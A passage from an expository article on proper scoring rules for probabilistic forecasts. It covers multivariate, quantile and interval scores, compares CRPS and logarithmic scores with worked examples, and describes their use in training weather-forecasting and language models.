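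The energy score penalizes errors in the mean much more than errors in correlation. If two quantities are independent and a forecaster sets both means one standard deviation too high, her expected penalty rises by about 47 percent. Pinson and Tastu found that the penalty rises more steeply when a forecaster overstates a correlation than when she understates it, so she has less reason to move away from assuming independence.

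Small differences are also hard to measure when the score comes from random draws. In a wind-power application with 645 dimensions, Pinson and Tastu used only 10 draws for each hour of a year, and the calculation still took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores.

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, offered an alternative that looks at the differences between pairs of quantities. The variogram score is the penalty

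VS(P, x) = Σ wᵢⱼ(|xᵢ − xⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs, the weights wᵢⱼ are nonnegative, and p is often 0.5. Two strongly correlated quantities tend to be close together, so a forecaster who understates their correlation predicts differences that are too large. With normal quantities of equal mean and variance, quoting 0.4 when the true correlation is 0.8 raises the expected variogram penalty by about 55 percent for p = 0.5.

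The number of forecasts needed to tell two forecasters apart depends on such percentages and on how much the forecasters' scores vary from one occasion to the next. But in simulations, Scheuerer and Hamill found the variogram score distinctly better at detecting wrong correlations, and they confirmed this with wind-speed forecasts at five wind parks in Colorado.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the average pth power of each pairwise difference. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) points out that an equal bias in every component cancels out. A forecast five degrees too warm at every weather station therefore gets the same score as one without the bias.

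It makes sense to use the variogram score alongside the energy score, which detects the shared bias that the variogram score misses. Scheuerer and Hamill themselves strongly recommended considering several scores, as quoted in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024). *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) applies both scores to models of how one car follows another. Errors in the predicted gap between the cars build up, so they are strongly correlated from one moment to the next. If the two scores favour different parameter values, the model may have the correlations wrong.

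### Scores for quantiles

Sometimes a forecaster can't specify a whole distribution but can give some of its quantiles. The quantile at level α is the value that the outcome has probability α of falling at or below. If she quotes r and the outcome is x, the usual penalty is

- α(x − r) if x is above r;
- (1 − α)(r − x) if x is at or below r.

Suppose a forecaster quotes 20 as the 0.9 quantile. The penalty is 1.8 if the outcome is 22, but only 0.2 if it is 18. For a quantile at level α, raising the quote slightly increases the penalty by 1 − α per unit if the outcome is below the quote and reduces it by α per unit if the outcome is above. The expected increase and reduction balance when the outcome has probability α of being below the quote, so quoting the true quantile minimizes the expected penalty. Averaging this penalty over all levels between 0 and 1 and doubling it gives the continuous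 ranked probability score (CRPS).

Gneiting and Raftery proved that a much larger family is proper. In reward form, it is

S(r, x) = αs(r) + (s(x) − s(r))1{x ≤ r} + h(x),

where s is any nondecreasing function and h is any function of the outcome. The usual score has s(x) = x and h(x) = −αx. (The 2005 version of the paper has the inequality the wrong way round when it writes out this special case.) Cervera and Muñoz had proved propriety for linear s in 1996 and asked whether there were any other proper scores for quantiles. The larger family showed that there were, but Gneiting and Raftery didn't know whether it included all of them.

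Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, combined results already in the literature, by Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), to show that the family contains every proper score for a single quantile that meets some smoothness conditions. Taking s to be the logarithm, for example, gives a score for positive quantities that depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome.

This matters in finance, where a quantile of a bank's possible losses is called its value-at-risk. Lopez in 1999 and Caporin in 2008 proposed penalties outside the family for scoring value-at-risk forecasts. Caporin found that these penalties often failed to distinguish the true model from its rivals, which the theorem explains. For conditional value-at-risk, the average loss beyond the quantile, Gneiting proved that no scoring function can make the true value the unique best forecast for every distribution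 in the usual broad classes.

### The interval score

A central 90 percent prediction interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, so the outcome has a 5 percent chance of falling on either side. More generally, for a central interval [l, u] with coverage 1 − α, the interval score is the penalty

- u − l if x is inside the interval;
- u − l + (2/α)(l − x) if x is below it;
- u − l + (2/α)(x − u) if x is above it.

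For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 to the penalty. If the forecaster quotes [10, 20] and the outcome is 15, the penalty is only the interval's width, 10. If the outcome is 22, the penalty is 10 + 20 × 2 = 50.

This score is the sum of the usual penalties for the two quantiles, multiplied by 2/α. In the reward formula above, it corresponds to s(x) = 2x/α for both quantiles and h(x) = −2x/α, although the 2005 version omits the 2 in h. The score is proper because moving the upper end out by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty, and subtracts 2/α when the outcome is beyond it. The move therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of an outcome beyond the upper end is more than α/2, or 5 percent for a 90 percent interval.

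The interval score goes back at least to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. In 1995, Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent penalty for 50 percent intervals and wrote that they saw no obvious way to game it. The score is proper, so a forecaster who wants the best expected score cannot do better by misreporting their beliefs.

### Why the narrowest interval can lose

It may seem natural to judge intervals by checking that they cover the outcome as often as promised and then choosing the narrowest. Kabaila and He (2001) gave an example in which this rule does not select the standard interval, and Gneiting and Raftery used it to test the interval score. The example is a series of numbers in which each value depends on the one before:

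Xₜ₊₁ = ½Xₜ + ½Xₜεₜ + εₜ,

where the εₜ are independent standard normal draws. Given Xₜ, the next value is normal with mean ½Xₜ and standard deviation |1 + ½Xₜ|. Some values are therefore much harder to predict than others, and a forecaster who has seen Xₜ knows which ones.

Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts for each of three kinds of 95 percent interval. The standard interval extends 1.96 times the current standard deviation on either side of the current mean. The fixed interval ignores Xₜ and uses the 2.5 and 97.5 percent points of the long-run distribution. The shortest-average interval has the smallest average width of any interval that covers 95 percent of outcomes overall.

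| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average penalty in the 2005 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Fixed | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Shortest-average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The penalties appear to be twice what the formula gives. The standard interval's average width of 4.00 implies an average standard deviation of 1.02 and an expected penalty of about 4.77. If all three penalties are doubled, their ranking stays the same.

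The shortest-average interval reduces its average width by covering less when the standard deviation is high, because coverage then requires more width. It covers the next value about 98 percent of the time when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only about 73 percent when it is 4, and from 7.36 upwards the interval shrinks to a single point. The forecaster thus claims certainty when the outcome is hardest to predict, and the interval score penalizes her for the large misses that follow. The standard interval has the best expected score under every proper rule for these two quantiles, because its ends are the true quantiles given what the forecaster knows.

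Overall coverage does not reveal this kind of failure, so *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) recommends also checking calibration within groups of forecasts, such as those for different regions or periods, and does this with decompositions of the interval score. In the simulation, grouping the forecasts by the current standard deviation would reveal the failure in both the fixed and the shortest-average intervals.

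### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters often publish a median and several central intervals for the number of cases or deaths. Bracher, Gneiting and Reich proposed the weighted interval score for such forecasts in 2020, and Lison, in *Interval Scoring*, a set of Python tools, implemented it alongside the original interval score. For a median m and K intervals, the penalty is

WIS = [½|x − m| + Σ (αₖ/2)ISₖ] / (K + ½),

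where ISₖ is the interval score of the kth interval, whose coverage is 1 − αₖ. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in the interval score, so a miss outside a 98 percent interval doesn't swamp everything else.

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 14, a 50 percent interval of [12, 17] and a 90 percent interval of [10, 20]. If the outcome is 22, the median is off by 8 and the interval scores are 25 and 50. Her penalty is (4 + 6.25 + 2.5)/2.5 = 5.1. If the outcome is 15, her penalty is 0.9.

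The weighted interval score is twice the average of the usual quantile penalties for the median and the ends of the intervals. It therefore approximates the CRPS when there are many intervals at evenly spaced quantile levels, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is only a median.

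## Which proper score should one use, to judge forecasts or to fit models?

### Sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest

Gneiting and Raftery compared six scores on weather forecasts. The University of Washington ran a five-member ensemble over the Pacific Northwest, starting the same weather model from the initial conditions of different weather centres. The data were 16,015 records from the first half of 2000, each pairing the ensemble's 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure with the pressure that followed. The ensemble's mean had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars, 1.55 times the five forecasts' typical spread of 2.13 millibars. Gneiting and Raftery say that ensemble forecasts typically spread too little, because they capture only some of the sources of uncertainty.

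A simple correction is to forecast a normal distribution centred on the ensemble's mean, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's. Gneiting and Raftery calculated the average of each score for values of r up to 5 to find the best r. They expected it to be above 1, and possibly near 1.55.

| Score | Proper? | Best r in the 2005 version |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical | Yes | 1.84 |
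| Quadratic | Yes | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 2.41 |
| Linear | No | 0.05 |
| Probability score | No | 0.02 |

The linear score is the forecast density at the observed pressure. The probability score, which meteorologists had used to assess ensembles, is the forecast probability of a pressure within 1 millibar of the observed one. Anyone who trusted these two scores would conclude that the ensemble's forecasts were far too wide, and would shrink a spread of 2 millibars to a tenth of a millibar or less.

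Both scores reward exaggerated certainty, as the linear score did in the rainy-day example. If the pressure follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.3 millibars, a forecaster who forecasts that distribution has an average probability score of 0.17. If she says the pressure will be exactly at the mean, her average rises to 0.24.

The four proper scores all correctly show that the ensemble spreads too little, but they give different estimates of how much. If the errors had been normal, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's for some fixed r, optimizing any of these scores would have recovered that r, given enough data. But no value of r makes this model right. The central 50 percent intervals covered half of the outcomes at r = 1.78, while the 90 percent intervals needed r = 2.11 to cover 90 percent.

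The logarithmic score gives the largest r because of cases where the five forecasts happened to agree closely and were all wrong. For normal forecasts, the best r² under this score is the average of (error/spread)² over all records. A record with a spread of 0.1 millibars and an error of 3 contributes 900 to that average. A hundred such records, 0.6 percent of the data, would alone raise r to about 2.4. Such cases count for much less under the CRPS.

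### Fitting a model with a score

The search for r is an example of what Gneiting and Raftery call optimum score estimation. To fit a model P_θ with unknown parameters θ to observations x₁, …, xₙ, choose the θ that maximises

Sₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ S(P_θ, xᵢ).

If the observations come from the model with parameters θ₀, this average approaches the expected score S(P_θ, P_θ₀) as the data accumulate. Under a strictly proper score, the expected score is highest only when P_θ is the true distribution, so under some regularity conditions the estimate approaches θ₀. A score that depends only on the forecast's mean can be proper but not strictly proper, and one could not use it to estimate the variance, however much data one had.

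If the model is wrong, there is no true θ₀, and the estimate instead approaches the parameters with the smallest divergence from the truth. Each score has its own divergence, which is why the pressure data led to four different estimates.

With the logarithmic score, Sₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood, so optimum score estimation becomes maximum likelihood, the most widely used method of fitting models. For two fully specified models, the difference between their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one model over the other. With the usual quantile penalty, optimum score estimation becomes quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978.

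In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and two colleagues fitted a regression model for weather forecasts by minimising the average CRPS penalty, and got better predictions than with maximum likelihood. The two methods treat outliers differently. When either method estimates the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, each observation pulls the estimate towards itself. Under maximum likelihood the pull is proportional to the distance z between them, while under the CRPS it is 2Φ(z) − 1, which never exceeds 1. If nine observations are at 0 and one is at 10, the maximum likelihood estimate is 1 and the minimum-CRPS estimate is 0.14.

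If the normal model is correct, however, the minimum-CRPS estimate of the mean has, in large samples, a variance about 5 percent higher than the maximum likelihood estimate (the ratio is π/3). That seems a small loss of precision if there is any real chance of bad data, but the comparison covers only this one simple problem.

### Should only the probability of what happened count?

The disagreement between proper scores is not peculiar to the pressure data. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compared two wrong forecasts of a standard normal quantity, one too wide by some factor and the other too narrow by the same factor. With a factor of 2, so that the forecasts have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the expected losses compared with the true forecast are:

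| Score | Loss if too wide | Loss if too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| Spherical | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Logarithmic | 0.318 | 0.807 |

The wide forecast scores better under the logarithmic and quadratic scores, the narrow one scores better under the CRPS, and the two tie under the spherical score. From top to bottom, the scores penalize excess narrowness more heavily relative to excess width, and the best r in the pressure study rises in the same order. Du warns against generalizing from the example, since other distributions can give other results. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, more data would not remove such disagreements, so choosing a score requires deciding which errors matter.

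One way to choose a score is on principle. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability given to a small interval around the true value. A score that depends only on the probability given to what happened is called local. Suppose two forecasters both gave sunshine a probability of 0.5, and the day is sunny. One gave cloud and rain 0.25 each, and the other gave cloud 0.5 and rain 0. They get the same logarithmic score, but their Brier penalties are 0.375 and 0.5, because the Brier score also depends on how they divided the remaining probability between cloud and rain.

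Bernardo showed that, for continuous quantities and under regularity conditions, every proper local score is the logarithmic score, up to a constant multiplier and an added term that depends only on the outcome. For yes-or-no events, locality doesn't narrow the choice, because the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome determines the rest of the forecast.

Du's main complaint about the CRPS is that a forecast scores well when the outcome is near its median, even if it gave that outcome no probability. Suppose forecaster A says that a quantity will be between −1.5 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.5, with all these values equally likely. Forecaster B moves both ranges one unit to the right, to −0.5 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2.5, with the same probabilities. If the outcome is 0, which only A had ruled out, A still gets the lower CRPS penalty, 0.42 against B's 0.54, because half of B's probability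 was far away, around 2.

Du also argues that the logarithmic score is easier to interpret. With logarithms to base 2, a lead of one point means that a forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability density her rival did. A smooth change of variable, such as forecasting the cube of the wind speed instead of the speed, does not affect the lead, because it changes both densities at the outcome by the same factor. Under the CRPS, such a change can reverse the ranking. Du recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation, though not necessarily using it alone.

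Gneiting and Raftery consider Bernardo's principle "subject to debate" and side with the meteorologists who wanted credit for near misses, especially when forecasts have several peaks. This credit has an odd result in A and B's case, but it seems right for the two temperature forecasters described earlier, one of whom missed by 1 degree and the other by 7.

They also object that the logarithmic score is sensitive to extreme cases. If the forecast is standard normal and the outcome is 5, the logarithmic penalty is 13.4 and the CRPS penalty is 4.4. If the outcome is 10, the penalties are 50.9 and 9.4, because the logarithmic penalty grows with the square of the distance and the CRPS penalty grows roughly in proportion to it. A few bad measurements can therefore decide a comparison under the logarithmic score. But if the outcomes are real, a forecaster who called them practically impossible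 may deserve the penalty. The choice depends on whether the user cares about such surprises, as an insurer would.

The logarithmic score requires a density, which an ensemble doesn't provide. Other models specify a density only up to a constant that is impractical to compute. The Hyvärinen score doesn't need that constant. For a single quantity, its penalty is (log p)″ + ½((log p)′)², evaluated at the outcome, and multiplying p by a constant changes neither derivative. The score is still local in a wider sense, because it depends only on the density very close to the outcome. Werner Ehm and Gneiting studied scores of this kind in *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011). According to Waghmare and Ziegel, fitting with this score contributed to the recent success of diffusion models, which generate images, audio and video.

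### Uncertain cases and extreme ones

Averaging CRPS over many forecasts gives more weight to errors on quantities that are harder to predict. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, considered two normal quantities with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If a forecaster states twice the correct standard deviation, her expected CRPS worsens by 0.0092 for the first quantity and 0.092 for the second. Her expected logarithmic score worsens by 0.318 for both. A model that predicts the more uncertain quantity well can therefore have the better average CRPS even if it is much worse at predicting the other.

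This affects the comparison of models that fill in a map from scattered measurements. The usual test is to leave out each measurement in turn and predict it from the rest. Predictions for isolated places are the most uncertain, so they dominate the average CRPS, even if most of the measurements are elsewhere.

Bolin and Wallin's alternative is the scaled CRPS. As a penalty, it is

E|X − x| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|,

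where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread. By itself, it would reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, and the second term removes that incentive. Doubling the standard deviation now costs 0.14 for both quantities. The score is proper, and it is as easy to calculate from an ensemble as the ordinary CRPS.

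Equal weight for every case isn't always desirable. Suppose, as in Bolin and Wallin's example, that one is predicting the number of people with a disease in each county. The CRPS gives more weight to populous counties, where the absolute errors are larger. A scaled score would remove this weighting, so a person in a small county would count for more than a person in a large one. The CRPS is less sensitive to outliers than the logarithmic score, but its penalty has no upper limit, so it isn't robust in Bolin and Wallin's stricter sense. They derive a version that is.

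None of these scores can guarantee that a forecast gets rare extremes right. Waghmare and Ziegel report a 2019 theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb which shows that, under weak conditions on the score and for any true distribution on the real line, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score as close to the best possible as one likes.

For example, suppose the true distribution is standard normal, and a forecaster gives it a weight of 0.999 and gives the remaining 0.001 to a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with two degrees of freedom. Her forecast gives values beyond ±10 a probability of about 1 in 100,000, when the true probability is about 1 in 10²³. Her expected CRPS penalty rises by only about 0.00000002, from 0.56, because the increase is proportional to the square of the weight on the heavy-tailed distribution. Her expected logarithmic penalty rises by at most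 about 0.001.

The opposite mistake can incur a much larger penalty. If the truth has the heavy tail and she quotes the normal distribution, her expected logarithmic penalty is infinite, though her CRPS loss is still tiny. Scores therefore differ in how sensitive they are to tails, but the theorem does mean that a nearly perfect average score is no evidence that a model can be trusted on a once-in-a-thousand-years flood.

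### Training weather and language models

Machine-learning models for weather forecasting are now commonly trained with proper scores. Earlier models minimised squared error, which blurred their forecasts and left their ensembles with too little spread. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, instead trained a model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with the CRPS, corrected for the small training ensembles of two or four members. Its forecasts were 5 to 20 percent better than those of the centre's physics-based ensemble for most upper-air variables, but worse in the stratosphere. ECMWF put the model into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report improvements of up to 25 percent and say that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have also adopted CRPS training. Results near the ground are more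 mixed. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts at surface weather stations and found that the CRPS of the raw AIFS forecasts was 4.6 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble's on day 1 and 3.7 percent worse on day 10.

Training on the CRPS at each grid point separately doesn't check whether neighbouring points fit together. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, therefore applied the CRPS to smoothed fields and to the remaining fine detail, which made the small-scale patterns more realistic and left forecast skill unchanged. The second version of the ensemble model, in operation since 12 May 2026, uses this method, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. The choice of score may matter less here than the theory suggests. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026),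 in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, trained the same model with the CRPS and with two forms of the energy score, and found broadly similar skill. In the tropics, training with an energy score for the whole globe gave somewhat worse forecasts, and training with one based mainly on local neighbourhoods gave somewhat better ones. Language models ordinarily learn to predict text by maximising the logarithmic score, but Shao and colleagues explored training them with the quadratic and spherical scores in 2024, as Waghmare and Ziegel note.
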